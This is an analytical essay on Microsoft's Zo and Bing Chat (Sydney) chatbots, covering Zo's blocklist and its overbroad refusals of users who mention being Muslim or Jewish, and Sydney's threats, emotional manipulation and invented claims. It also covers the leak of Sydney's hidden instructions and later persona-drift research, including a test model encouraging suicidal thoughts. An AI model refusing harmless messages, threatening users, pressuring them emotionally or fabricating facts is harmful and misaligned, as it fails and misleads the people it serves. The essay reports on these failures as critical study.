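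Zo's persona seems to have grown younger. In TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft’s new Zo chatbot dodges politics, doesn’t always make sense* (2016), Zo identified itself as a 22-year-old woman. By 2018 the face on its website looked about 14 to Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin, who wrote about Zo for Quartz, and Zo's tagline was "AI with #friendgoals". It offered games of Would You Rather, sent animated pictures and complained when asked to do maths. Zo was intended for teenagers, who were likely to mention bullying, family celebrations and religion at home.

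### Pickles instead of politics

Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism* described one of the first tests of Zo. When the reporter asked whether Donald Trump, then president-elect, was racist, Zo replied "that kinda language is just not a good look". When asked whether Hillary Clinton was a crook, it said that people weren't supposed to discuss politics casually. It also refused to talk about Brexit or Black Lives Matter. After these four refusals, the reporter asked what Zo did want to talk about, and it chose who invented the first pickle.

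Many people would also dodge such loaded questions, so a test published by TechCentral.ie was more revealing. A reporter from the IDG News Service casually mentioned Trump's conversation with the leader of Taiwan, which was in the news that week, and Zo replied that it wasn't interested in discussing politics. The reporter had not asked for an opinion or insulted anyone, so the name or the subject alone apparently triggered the refusal.

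Zo's answer about Trump also treated a question about racism as if it were offensive. People have to mention racism to object to it, so a chatbot that reacts this way will scold them along with the racists.

Bloomberg also sent Zo an animated image of Hitler, a subject Tay had mishandled in its photograph game. Zo replied that it couldn't read that type of file yet. Bloomberg pointed out that Zo had passed the test only because of this technical limitation.

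### How a topic block works

Zo's refusals seem to come from a topic block. Microsoft never published Zo's blocklist, but *Let's Talk About Race* (Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor, 2018) explains how such systems generally work. The developer draws up a list of character strings, which may be whole words or parts of words. The program checks each message against the list. If it finds a match, it can discard the message or send a prepared reply that warns the user off the subject.

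Filters that match partial words catch variants of a slur, but they also block innocent words that contain the same letters. Schlesinger and colleagues discuss the programmer Darius Kazemi's public word filter for Twitter bots, which blocks "Pakistan" because its first four letters are a slur, and also blocks "homogenous". Kazemi said he was willing to lose a few such words to keep slurs out.

A developer can partly solve this problem by matching only whole words, at the risk of missing new spellings. That would not help a user who writes "I'm Muslim", because the mistake there is treating the word "Muslim" itself as a sign of trouble. To avoid that mistake, the program has to use context to determine who is speaking about whom and what the speaker wants. "I get bullied for being Muslim" and "Muslims deserve to be bullied" share most of their important words, but only the second is hostile.

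Kazemi's filter checks what the bot is about to say. If it rejects a tweet, the bot can post another, and nobody notices. Zo evidently checked what users said to it, so every mistake affected someone waiting for an answer. Microsoft had a reason to check users' messages, because a filter on the chatbot's own words cannot catch a plain "yes" in reply to a vile question. But a list that suits a bot posting on its own may be far too broad for a chatbot that people confide in.

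### Bullied, but not for being Muslim

Stuart-Ulin, who chatted with Zo from time to time for over a year on Messenger and Kik, described these mistakes from a user's perspective in a Quartz opinion piece at the end of July 2018. She sometimes sent Zo two versions of a message and compared the replies. When she wrote "I get bullied sometimes", Zo replied sympathetically and asked what had happened. When she added "for being Muslim", Zo gave replies such as "so i really have no interest in chatting about religion", and in another reply told her to stop talking politics.

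In a second comparison, Zo sent her a song, and brushed her off when she said it had "played at my bar mitzvah". When she wrote "We have church on Sunday", Zo answered, "sure, but I have to go to work after." Zo also refused to engage with words such as "Jews", "Arabs" and "the Middle East", and with the names of well-known American politicians. For much of the year it reacted badly even to mentions of Iraq and Iran, including when she used the name of the country as a greeting. If she kept returning to a blocked subject, Zo ended the conversation, once with "like im better than u bye".

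The bullying test is good evidence because only three words changed between the two messages, so it is hard to attribute the difference in Zo's replies to anything else. The comparison between the bar mitzvah and church is weaker because the sentences differ in more than religion. A fairer test would have compared "played at my bar mitzvah" with "played at my confirmation". Stuart-Ulin was also one journalist making informal checks, and could easily have remembered the refusals better than the dull conversations between them. She did not report how many times she repeated each message or how often Zo answered normally, so it is impossible to tell from her tests how often Zo rebuffed its users.

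They show that it could happen, and early tests by other reporters suggest the same. Microsoft did not dispute her examples. A spokesperson told Quartz that Zo was an "incubation" to find out how social chatbots could be helpful, and that the company used checks and balances to protect it from exploitation. Microsoft said it was refining Zo's boundaries and reducing bias as it worked with more than 100 million conversations. It declined to say why "bar mitzvah" drew a refusal.

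Zo changed slightly after Stuart-Ulin asked for comment. When she mentioned Jews or Arabs, it now tried to change the subject first, but still left the conversation if she persisted. It also became somewhat more tolerant of country names. The other blocks she had described remained, and Microsoft would not say whether Zo would ever be able to discuss such things. The speed of the change suggests that staff edited a rule, because retraining a model would probably have taken longer and given them less control over the result.

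Stuart-Ulin wrote that someone had trained Zo to "think" that certain religions and peoples were subversive, but a word list could block those subjects without the chatbot believing anything about them. She argued more persuasively that nearly all the blocked subjects matched what trolls had got Tay to talk about. Microsoft seems to have drawn up the list with those trolls in mind. Such a list will inevitably include the names of the groups the trolls attacked, which members of those groups also use to describe themselves.

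### What the blocks missed

In July 2017, partway through Stuart-Ulin's conversations with Zo, BuzzFeed News reported that the chatbot had called the Quran "very violent" in its fourth message to the reporter, Alex Kantrowitz. According to Neowin, Kantrowitz first typed only the name of Sarah Palin, the former Republican candidate for vice-president, and Zo replied with its stock line about people saying awful things when they talk politics. He then asked what it thought about healthcare, and Zo answered, "The far majority practise it peacefully but the quaran is very violent."

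No troll had dictated this sentence, and the question did not mention religion. It reads like one side of an argument between other people about Islam. Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that it had drawn Zo's personality from publicly available conversations and some private chats, so the sentence, or something close to it, may well have come from there. The misspelling may also have mattered. If Zo checked its replies against a list that included "Quran", a simple filter would still have missed "quaran", though this explanation is only a guess.

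The block therefore kept Zo from replying to a politician's name, which was harmless, but not from making a slight against a religion. Kantrowitz also typed Osama bin Laden's name, and Zo replied that bin Laden's capture had followed years of intelligence gathering under more than one administration. BuzzFeed News counted this as another failure because Microsoft had programmed Zo to avoid politics. The block did fail, but the remark itself was mild enough to print in a newspaper.

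Microsoft said that such replies were rare and that it had taken action to eliminate them. It said it had seen no coordinated attempt to corrupt Zo, was pretty happy with Zo's progress and would keep it running. It also told BuzzFeed News that its problem with the controversial answers was that they wouldn't encourage people to keep talking to Zo. Judging an insult to a religion this way makes some sense if the aim is more turns per session, as it was for the Xiaoice team, but it is a rather cold response to a Muslim teenager who had just read the remark.

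Microsoft did not say what action it took in response to the Quran remark. If staff simply added more words about Islam to the list, refusals like those in Stuart-Ulin's tests would have become more common.

Later that month Zo embarrassed Microsoft again, more amusingly, by criticising Windows. A user asked whether Windows 10 was good, and Zo answered with an old joke about programmers passing off faults as features. When asked why, it said, "Because it's Windows latest attempt at Spyware." NTD reported that the exchange had first appeared on the technology site Slashdot and that another journalist had then got Zo to repeat it. Silicon UK's *Microsoft Zo AI Turns Its Virtual Nose Up At Windows 10* described other screenshots in which Zo preferred Windows 7 to Windows 10, and Linux to Windows.

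These jokes hurt nobody, and some users probably liked Zo better for them. But they suggest that Microsoft had blocked the subjects that had caused trouble with Tay and let Zo repeat common internet opinion on everything else, including Microsoft's main product.

Andy Mauro, whose company Automat made chatbots for businesses, told Quartz that bias can get into a chatbot through its programmers or its data. Zo seems to have had both problems. Its programmers probably caused the refusals, and the remark about the Quran more likely came from its data. Forbidding more words could do little about bias from the data, because most offensive sentences contain no forbidden word.

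### An invented case of 100,000 messages

The two errors, over-blocking and under-blocking, are easier to compare with numbers. *All the numbers in this example are invented, because Microsoft never published Zo's error rates.*

Suppose a chatbot refuses every message that contains a blocked word, and users send it 1,000 such messages. In 50 of them, the sender is trying to provoke an ugly reply. The other 950 are harmless remarks about bar mitzvahs, the news or a holiday in Iran, so 95% of the chatbot's refusals are mistakes.

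Suppose also that another 150 hostile messages contain no blocked word, because their senders misspelled it or used a euphemism. The block lets all of these through, so it catches a quarter of the 200 hostile messages.

When hostile messages are this rare, overall accuracy, a common measure, is almost no help in judging whether a block is worth having. The chatbot has handled 98,900 of the 100,000 messages correctly, or 98.9%, but a chatbot with no block would make only 200 mistakes and score 99.8%.

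A better way to decide is to weigh the harm of each error. The block stops 50 hostile messages but also causes 950 needless refusals, so it is worthwhile if letting one hostile message through does more than 19 times as much harm as one needless refusal. Many hostile messages would not have produced an ugly reply anyway. If only one in ten would have, the block prevents five such replies, and each would have to be more than 190 times as harmful as a refusal. Microsoft might well have thought they were that harmful so soon after Tay, since a screenshot of one ugly reply could revive the story.

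That calculation leaves out who receives the refusals. Suppose that 2,000 of the harmless messages come from Jewish and Muslim users, and that 400 of the 950 mistaken refusals go to them. The chatbot then refuses 20% of their harmless messages, but only about 0.6% of everyone else's (550 of 97,800). A Muslim teenager might run into the block every day, while most users would hardly notice it.

Suppose Microsoft had owned a program that judged whole messages in context, and that it caught 80% of hostile messages and wrongly refused only 1% of harmless ones.

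| Invented example | Topic block | Program that judges context |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile messages caught | 50 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Hostile messages let through | 150 | 40 |
| Harmless messages refused | 950 of 99,800 | 998 of 99,800 |
| Share of refusals that are justified | 5% | about 14% |

The better program catches more than three times as many hostile messages, but it also refuses slightly more harmless ones, because harmless messages are so numerous that even 1% of them is a lot. Its advantage for ordinary users is that its mistakes need not fall on the same people each time. They still might, since a program trained on the internet could learn by itself to associate the word "Muslim" with hostility.

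People who test large language models call the first kind of error over-refusal. In 2025 and 2026, they usually measure it by giving a model harmless requests that look dangerous, such as asking how to kill a frozen computer program, alongside harmful requests, and reporting how often it refuses each kind. They need both figures because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the harmful requests. Stuart-Ulin's pairs of messages were a small, informal version of the harmless half of such a test.

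### The argument that a list can't handle race

Schlesinger and colleagues made the fullest case against relying on word lists in a 2018 paper at CHI, the main conference on how people use computers. One of them, Kenton O'Hara, worked for Microsoft Research. They wrote that developers treated the word list as the default fail-safe against racist talk. After Tay, makers of Twitter bots had been astonished that Microsoft had apparently not used one, and Zo could be read as Microsoft's answer to them.

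They object that racist talk is only a small part of what they call race-talk, which also includes history, family, music, dialect and complaints about racism. A list removes words from all these conversations, but the racism remains because people can express it without them. They quote the novelist Gloria Naylor, who described how the Black people in her grandmother's living room took a slur that white people used against them and gave it other meanings. Naylor added that nobody in the room was naive enough to think the word would disappear from white people's minds if they stopped saying it.

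Schlesinger and colleagues also chatted with Zo themselves, on Messenger in September 2017. They told it about A Tribe Called Red, a Canadian group that mixes hip-hop with the music of First Nations, the Indigenous peoples of Canada. Zo didn't recognize the name, so they suggested that it look the group up. A few turns later Zo mentioned the group again with some enthusiasm, which was impressive for a chatbot at the time. When the researchers asked what it thought, mistyping "think" as "thing", Zo replied "Choctaw".

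The Choctaw are an Indigenous people from the southeast of what is now the United States and have no particular connection with the band. Schlesinger and colleagues suggested that the program had put the band's name in a category of Indigenous things and offered another item from it. They called the reply discriminatory because it treats thousands of different nations as interchangeable. This is only one reply, and the typing error may have contributed to it. But it illustrates their point well, because "Choctaw" is a respectful word that no sensible blocklist would include, and the reply was wrong only as an answer to that question.

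They also noticed that Zo knew many electronic bands made up of white men but struggled with the names of Black hip-hop artists. Blocking offensive words would not fix this. A Black teenager who wanted to talk about music would find Zo duller than a white teenager would, without ever triggering a refusal.

They proposed that developers collect and pay for conversations in which people talk about race well, and train chatbots on those, because a collection gathered without thinking about race will mostly record white people's conversations. They also proposed that chatbots be able to detect when they can't handle a topic. Instead of one chatbot that tries to discuss everything with everyone, developers could build several with different knowledge, and each could bring in another when needed.

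They also wanted neural networks that developers could adjust after finding a fault. As an example, they described research on predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A neural network made the most accurate predictions, but the researchers judged it too dangerous to use on patients. A simpler model trained on the same records had learned that patients with asthma were at low risk of dying. Few of them died because hospitals always admitted them, knowing their risk was high. Researchers could see and correct this error in the simpler model, but they could not easily inspect or repair the neural network. A chatbot can learn an equally misleading pattern about race, and its developers may then have little choice but to block the subject.

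Schlesinger and colleagues are convincing about what word lists cannot do, but their argument is weaker as advice to a company in 2016, because they did not build or test any of their alternatives. They said that better collections of conversations needed only money and effort, but they also called the use of language in context an "incredibly difficult and under-researched" problem. A chatbot trained on thoughtful conversations about race might still have said something dreadful to a determined troll. They also treated it as well documented that Tay learned its abuse from 4chan users, but the surviving evidence doesn't establish this.

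### Was blocking a sensible choice?

Given those tools, blocking some subjects was reasonable. Microsoft could not build a program that reliably told a confession from a provocation, and the Quran remark shows what could happen when Zo discussed religion. Stuart-Ulin herself acknowledged that it is easier to program a chatbot to avoid certain words than to teach it nuance, and that even people can struggle to tell casual use of a phrase about Jews from antisemitic use. Some outsiders had also recommended this kind of block after Tay, and Microsoft already filtered political subjects for Xiaoice.

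The list could still have been much shorter. Trolls don't often use the phrase "bar mitzvah", but a 13-year-old Jewish user might bring it up every week for months. Removing it would have required no new technology. Before the launch, Microsoft could have tested the words its intended users were likely to say.

Microsoft could have changed the replies even more easily. Whoever wrote "like im better than u bye" was writing for a flippant persona and probably imagined that the user was a troll. Zo could have given a bullied user an equally safe prepared reply, saying that it was sorry and wasn't good at talking about religion, and asking whether there was an adult she could tell. Shum and colleagues wrote in their design principles that a social chatbot must understand its users' emotional needs, and by that standard Zo failed a user who needed a kind answer.

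Other companies had gentler or more selective methods by 2018. Automat used what it called "troll models" to distinguish customers with a strongly worded complaint from people swearing at a bot for fun. It answered the trolls with a stern, blank-faced emoji. Mauro told Quartz that this worked "really well", but he was describing his own product, and people bring up religion less often with a business chatbot than teenagers do with a social one.

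### Closure in 2019

Microsoft shut Zo down in stages. On 1 March 2019 Zo stopped posting on Instagram, Twitter and Facebook, and on 7 March it stopped chatting on Twitter, Skype and Kik. On 19 July it disappeared from Facebook and from Samsung phones on the AT&T network. GroupMe users could talk to it until 7 September.

Microsoft does not appear to have given a public reason for closing Zo. Nothing connects the closure to the Quartz article, which had appeared several months earlier, and if Microsoft had been responding to a scandal, it would be unlikely to have left the chatbot running on GroupMe for another six months. Microsoft had called Zo an experiment from the beginning, so it may have learned what it wanted to know or decided to spend the money elsewhere.

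## What Sydney did, and whether it was the same failure as Tay

Bing Chat mostly failed in a different way from Tay. Tay's attackers got it to post abuse publicly on Twitter. Bing Chat argued with people, threatened them and in one case declared its love, all in private conversations. Some of those conversations began with an ordinary question from someone who meant no harm.

### The first ten days

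Microsoft announced Bing Chat on 7 February 2023 and began admitting people from a waiting list. Some of the first complaints were about factual errors. *Bing* (Willison, 2023), a post on Willison's programming blog, reports that Dmitri Brereton checked the examples in the launch demonstration and found that Bing Chat had invented many of the figures in a comparison of two clothing companies. Users also obtained and published Bing Chat's hidden instructions, which revealed the code name Sydney. The timeline in *Notes from Bing Chat* (Willison, 2024) dates a news report about this to 10 February.

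On 12 February 2023 a Reddit user asked Bing Chat where the new Avatar film was showing. It replied that the film would not come out until December 2022, but it also gave the day's date correctly. When the user pointed out the contradiction, Bing Chat said the year was 2022 and suggested that the user's phone, which showed 2023, might have a virus. As the argument went on, it wrote, "You have not been a good user," and offered a button for the user to admit being wrong and apologise.

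Another Reddit user asked Bing Chat whether it remembered their previous conversation. It claimed that it did and produced an empty box. When the user pointed this out, it wrote that it must have lost some of its memories, and then that this made it sad and scared. When the user explained that Microsoft had designed it to forget, it replied, "Why do I have to be Bing Search?"

Bing Chat was more hostile to people who had published its instructions. One of them, Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, asked what it knew about him and whether protecting its rules mattered more to it than not harming him. Bing Chat searched for his name, found his tweets and called him a potential threat. It wrote that its rules mattered more, and that it would report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again, although it had no means of reporting anyone.

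The best-documented conversation took place on the evening of 14 February. Roose (2023) described his two hours with Bing Chat in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, which The New York Times published with the transcript two days later.

Roose sent 61 messages. He started by asking Bing Chat about its name, its rules and what stressed it. In his 15th message, he brought up Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of a person that they hide and repress. In his 16th, he asked Bing Chat to speak from its shadow self and be as unfiltered as possible. It answered with a long list of wishes, including "I want to be alive."

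Roose then asked which destructive acts would satisfy the shadow self. Bing Chat began to list some, and a safety filter deleted the list. After more such questions, it called him pushy and manipulative and asked him to leave it alone. He apologised and they agreed to be friends. In reply to his 44th message, it told him its secret was that it was really Sydney and was in love with him.

When Roose said he was married, Sydney insisted that he did not love his spouse and that their Valentine's Day dinner had been boring. Roose tried to change the subject five times, the last time by asking for help buying a rake. Sydney gave him a sensible guide to materials, sizes and handles, but two messages later it was talking about love again.

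The Times said it had deleted nothing from the transcript except a few annotations with links. The other exchanges survive as screenshots, which people can fake. Willison thought they were genuine because they resembled one another so closely, and O'Reilly's *Sydney and the Bard* mentioned many reports from testers who had reproduced the failures.

It is much harder to say how often Bing Chat behaved like this, because people post threatening conversations and not routine ones. *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft's review of the first week, reported that 71% of testers, across more than 169 countries, had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs up. That figure covers search answers as well as chat, so it doesn't measure how often long conversations went wrong. Fortune (2023) wrote that Bing had swung to "continually professing adoration for its users", but the example it gave was Roose's conversation.

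### How Bing Chat produced a reply

Xiaoice took most of its replies from a store of existing sentences. Bing Chat generated its replies word by word, roughly as follows:

1. The program starts a text with the system prompt. The version that users published told the model to identify itself as Bing Search, keep the name Sydney secret, and be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging".
2. It adds the conversation so far, including the model's own replies, and the user's new message.
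3. If a search might help, the model writes a query. The program runs it and adds the results to the text. The published instructions allowed up to three searches for each reply.
4. The model calculates a probability for every word that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.
5. A separate filter checks the reply as it appears and can delete it.

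In symbols, the fourth step calculates P(next word | instructions, conversation, search results). Nothing in this calculation guarantees that the chatbot will follow the instructions. *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) gives an example from ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022. Someone told it never to reply with the phrase "two bits", and it agreed. The person then typed "Shave and a haircut...", the first half of an old musical joke, and ChatGPT answered "two bits!" before apologising. The first half of the joke had made those words so likely that the instruction didn't prevent them.

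Bing Chat's threat to von Hagen seems to have come from a similar mixture. Under its published instructions, Bing Chat was supposed to respond to requests for harmful content by adding a disclaimer, summarising the search results harmlessly, or doing a similar but harmless task. Its reply combined this rule with a threat of retaliation. It wrote that it would not harm him unless he harmed it first or requested harmful content, in which case it would do one of those three things. Von Hagen's question had already presented protecting the rules and not harming him as competing aims.

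Bing Chat started each conversation without the previous ones, and its model changed only when its developers retrained it. It could therefore learn a great deal from a user within one conversation, in that every message affected the replies that followed, but it did not pass any of this directly to other users.

Outsiders can't be sure that the published instructions were complete. Several users obtained nearly the same text in different ways, which suggests that much of it was real. But Mikhail Parakhin, an executive who worked on Bing, hinted on Twitter that the actual prompt also contained sample conversations.

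### Microsoft's explanation: long conversations

In its review of the first week, Microsoft said that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". It explained that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. Microsoft added that this took a lot of prompting and that most people would not run into it.

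Parakhin was more specific, writing that the model lost track of who had said what. If the text so far was an argument, the model continued it, and it might even predict the user's next line instead of answering.

Roose's transcript supports much of this. The first alarming reply came at his 16th message, almost exactly where Microsoft put the threshold. Bing Chat also kept repeating his own sentences back to him. When he said he liked it as a chatbot but that this was "pretty weird", it answered that it was glad he liked it as a chatbot but that this was "pretty normal". It became repetitive too, ending 13 replies in a row by asking whether he believed, trusted and liked it.

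The explanation fits the other cases less well. Bing Chat threatened von Hagen in reply to a single question, and the conversation about memory went wrong after two or three. In the dispute over the date, Bing Chat accused the user of wasting its time at about the eighth message that Willison quoted, but he quoted only highlights, so there may have been more messages.

Copying the user's tone cannot be the whole cause either. The Avatar fan contradicted Bing Chat but stayed civil, and once assured it of good intentions. Roose encouraged intimacy by telling Bing Chat that he trusted and liked it, but Bing Chat had already suggested friendship in its reply to his 14th message. When he later wrote that the conversation was becoming uncomfortable, a model that simply copied his tone would have become less affectionate, but Bing Chat apologised and went straight back to talking about love.

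The hidden instructions still influenced Sydney's replies late in its long session with Roose. Its confession, 44 messages in, was full of their wording. It denied being a system that gave "informative, visual, logical and actionable" responses, a list taken from the instructions, and claimed to be a creative, entertaining and engaging one. The instructions had also given the model a name and told it to keep the name secret, so when Roose asked for something it had never told anyone, the name was an obvious thing to reveal.

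Kevin Scott admitted to Roose that he did not know why Bing Chat had declared its love. He thought the length and range of the conversation might have contributed.

### Too little training

A newly built language model continues whatever text it receives, in whatever voice the text suggests. Developers then train it further so that it responds in a dependable manner. In the simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample conversations. For ChatGPT, OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's own replies and training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

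Willison noticed that ChatGPT had been public since the end of November without producing anything like Bing Chat's range of strange replies. He wondered whether Microsoft had skipped RLHF and relied on written instructions. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, was also struck by the contrast. He collected examples in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and wrote that he was surprised at how bad the fine-tuning appeared to be. He did not know the reason, but offered as speculation a "scary hypothesis" that Bing Chat used a larger model than ChatGPT and that such failures are harder to remove from larger models.

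In the discussion under the post, the writer Gwern Branwen guessed instead that OpenAI had given Microsoft an early copy of GPT-4, its next model, before applying any RLHF. Microsoft, he suggested, had then hurriedly fine-tuned it on sample dialogues. He based this on the short time between ChatGPT's success and Bing Chat's launch, on Microsoft's accounts of the training, which did not mention RLHF, and on Sydney's habit of repeating itself, which is typical of models without RLHF.

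Branwen also suggested why such a model would get steadily worse in a long conversation. A model that has only imitated good conversations has had little training in recovering from a bad one. Once an odd reply is part of the text it is continuing, the most likely next reply is also odd. RLHF trains a model on its own replies, including the bad ones, so it can learn to return to normal.

An example with invented numbers shows how much recovery matters. Suppose that, at each reply, a chatbot in its intended persona has a 5% chance of leaving it. If it never returns, the chance that it is out of character at the *n*th reply is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. If it instead has a 50% chance of returning at each reply once out of character, that chance is (0.05 ÷ 0.55) × (1 − 0.45ⁿ), which never rises above about 9%.

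| Invented example | Never comes back | Comes back half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Out of character at the 3rd reply | 14% | 8% |
| At the 15th | 54% | 9% |
| At the 44th | 90% | 9% |

The two chatbots look fairly similar in a three-message conversation, which Parakhin said was the length of most Bing Chat conversations at first, but completely different after two hours of conversation. A real model's chance of slipping would vary from reply to reply, because it depends so much on what the user writes.

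Branwen's guess was partly right. In March 2023 Microsoft confirmed that Bing Chat ran on an early version of GPT-4, and The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about releasing it without more training. Branwen also treats the absence of RLHF as confirmed, but the public evidence for that is weaker. He relied partly on a tweet from Parakhin in March, which said that Bing's new conversation modes used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". This shows that Microsoft was using RLHF by then, but not whether it had used any in February. Branwen wavered at one point, after an anonymous source told him that the model was not GPT-4.

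Too little training is still the best explanation for why Bing Chat behaved so much worse than ChatGPT, since both used OpenAI's models and people tried to break both. But it doesn't explain why the misbehaviour took the form of threats and romance.

### Imitating stories

Several people looked for an explanation in the model's training text. Roose wondered whether the model was drawing on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human. Willison thought it had absorbed too much bad science fiction, and stressed that in the conversation about memory it was predicting likely text, not having an existential crisis. McGregor compared chatbots to improvising actors, who accept whatever premise a partner introduces and build on it. When Roose asked the chatbot about its shadow self, he gave it the premise of a machine with hidden desires, which it could develop by drawing on the many existing stories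 about such machines.

Sydney's answers about its makers are good evidence that it was improvising. When Roose asked who had built it, it named Alice, Bob and Carol, the stock names in computer-science examples. When pressed, it added surnames and funny anecdotes, including one about Alice putting salt in her husband's birthday cake. Roose could not find the names on the companies' websites, and Sydney then said that its creators used false names for security. It made up each new claim to support the last one, much as it had changed the year to fit its mistake about the film. There is no reason to give its statements about its feelings more credit than these inventions.

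Arguments on internet forums may have shaped Sydney's behavior as much as fiction did. McGregor pointed out that forums are a common source of training text. It is common there to see someone who is wrong about a date respond by attacking the other person's attitude.

But nobody outside OpenAI and Microsoft knows what was in the training text, so this explanation is hard to test. McGregor claimed that the hidden rules, the earlier messages or the statistics of human speech online could explain every reply in Roose's transcript. That is probably true, but it would also be true of almost any other transcript, including an ordinary one. ChatGPT must also have learned from a lot of science fiction, and it rarely behaved like this.

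### Search results about Sydney

Unlike most chatbots at the time, Bing Chat could also search the web, where people were writing about it. If somebody asked about Sydney, the program might add reports of Sydney's threats to the text from which the model predicted its reply. A model that continues text in the voice the text suggests could then use those reports as a description of its own behavior.

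Bing Chat displayed its search queries, so the mechanism was visible in von Hagen's case. It searched for his name and for "Bing Chat", and its reply mentioned his tweets about the rules. According to the title of a 14 February news report listed in Willison's timeline, Bing Chat "loses its mind when fed Ars Technica article". Hubinger's post describes a user who asked Bing Chat to translate some of its stranger statements. The user had removed every mention of the source, but Bing Chat apparently found out where the text came from and responded to that.

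Xiaoice's store had a similar weakness on rare subjects. There was very little about Sydney on the web in its first week, so a few widely shared posts could make up most of what a search returned. Branwen believed that Bing Chat was soon retrieving the LessWrong discussion, and warned readers that writing about Sydney would change it. Some screenshots seemed to support him, but a user who asks about the discussion also steers the conversation towards it.

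Search results can't have caused all of Sydney's behavior. Sydney declared its love for Roose without knowing his name, as he pointed out. Mollman reported that a user in India had complained about a hostile Sydney in November 2022, months before there was any press coverage to retrieve.

The four explanations are compatible, and each accounts for something the others don't. Weak training probably left the model without a firm persona. Long, personal conversations then gave it more chances to depart from the persona, search results led it to treat particular people as enemies, and its training text gave it examples of the kind of things it said.

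### Later research on persona drift

When a chatbot drifts away from its intended persona like this, researchers now call it "persona drift", and since 2025 they have been able to measure it inside some models. None of the studies below used Bing Chat or its version of GPT-4, so they can show only that a mechanism is plausible.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic published *Persona Vectors*, a method for finding a character trait in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how the method works. It starts from a plain description of a trait and automatically produces one set of replies that express the trait and another that don't. The persona vector is the average activation for the first set minus the average for the second. Developers can watch a model's activations for movement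 along the vector, which may reveal a change of character. They can also add a multiple of the vector to the activations to strengthen the trait, or subtract one to weaken it, without retraining the model. Researchers later made ten such vectors, one for each end of the five scales psychologists use to describe personality, and found they could combine them.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) examines where a model's normal helpful persona sits among all the characters it could play, a question closer to Sydney's case. The researchers used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, from consultant and tutor to ghost and leviathan. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. Another model judged whether each answer was in character, and the researchers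 averaged the activations for those that were.

In all three models, the roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the ordinary assistant. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end of the scale, and bards, ghosts and tricksters were at the other. The correlation between any two models on this measure was above 0.92. The ordinary assistant persona was almost at the end of the scale, 3% of the way along it.

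Lu and colleagues defined the "Assistant Axis" as the average activation of the normal assistant minus the average for all the roles. When they pushed a model slightly away from the assistant along this axis, it became more likely to claim to be somebody else. When they pushed harder, it often began to write in a mystical, theatrical style.

They also tracked models along the axis during conversations. Coding, how-to questions and other tasks with clear limits kept a model near its normal persona. It drifted when a user was emotionally vulnerable or pressed it to reflect on its own workings. In one test, Llama talked to a simulated user in distress, moved steadily away from the assistant end, and finally encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. The researchers could reduce such replies with "activation capping", which pulls activations back only when they leave their normal range along the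 axis. They reported that this did not damage the models' abilities.

Roose's conversation fits these findings well. By his sixth message he was asking Bing Chat how it felt about its rules, the kind of question that caused drift. His request for a rake, a task with clear limits, brought the search persona back at once. But the persona did not last, perhaps because two hours of talk about feelings were still in the text.

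All three models drifted even though they had been trained to take on an assistant persona. Lu and colleagues concluded that such training only "loosely tethers" a model to its persona. More of it would probably have made Sydney appear less often, but Microsoft could not have relied on it to keep Sydney from appearing in every long conversation. This evidence is limited because the distressed user was simulated, and a model's distance along one axis is a simplified measure of its character.

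### Tay and Sydney compared

| | Tay | Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| Who started the bad exchanges | Mostly people trying to provoke it | Sometimes the user, sometimes the chatbot |
| Whether users' words changed replies to others | Possibly, but the evidence is weak | Not directly; published posts could return through search |
| Setting | Public posts | Private conversations that users published |
| Kind of harm | Hate speech and insults to named people | False claims, threats and emotional pressure on the user |
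| Ease of repair | Easy if the repeat command was the cause | Quick to contain, slow to cure |

Organised trolls started most of Tay's bad exchanges, although it also produced some offensive posts without a command. With Sydney the blame is harder to divide. Roose said he had pushed Bing Chat out of its comfort zone, and he asked for dark fantasies several times after it had asked him to stop, but he did not ask it to love him. The person looking for a cinema had only disagreed with it about the year. A company can reasonably say that it did not expect a coordinated attack, but it is harder to say that it did not expect a customer to correct its search engine.

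Neither Tay nor Bing Chat is a clear case of a chatbot learning from its users. Nobody has shown that Tay absorbed abuse from some users and repeated it to others. Bing Chat's model stayed the same from one conversation to the next, so Roose's conversation could not have directly led it to declare love to other users. But Bing Chat could search the web, so an account of one user's conversation, once posted online, could influence another user's within days. This seems to have mainly affected people who asked about Sydney or had written about it.

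Tay insulted people in public, while Sydney's replies went to one user, who then chose whether to publish them. Millions read Roose's transcript, but as a report about a faulty product. The private setting left the user alone with the chatbot, and it did not protect Microsoft's reputation for long.

Tay insulted groups of people and individuals such as Zoe Quinn. Futurism reported that Bing Chat had also produced lists of ethnic slurs, but it became notorious for replies that put pressure on the person talking to it. Roose, who knew how language models work, had trouble sleeping after his conversation with it. He worried less about factual errors than about chatbots learning to persuade people to do harmful things. There is no sign that Sydney persuaded anyone to do anything, but a lonelier user might have found it harder to dismiss a message saying that only Sydney understood them.

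If the repeat command caused most of Tay's trouble, a programmer could have fixed most of it in an afternoon by removing that command. Sydney had no such command. Microsoft could contain the problem within days by limiting session length, but the tendency lay in the model's billions of parameters, which nobody can read or edit one by one.

### Whether the earlier safeguards would have worked

A ban on learning from users would have done almost nothing, because Bing Chat already kept users' conversations apart. Taken literally, the ban would also have covered earlier messages in the same conversation, so Bing Chat could not have answered follow-up questions. A narrower rule against retrieving pages about Bing Chat or the person asking might have helped a little. The program would not have found von Hagen's tweets, but it also could not have found news about Bing Chat for users who wanted it.

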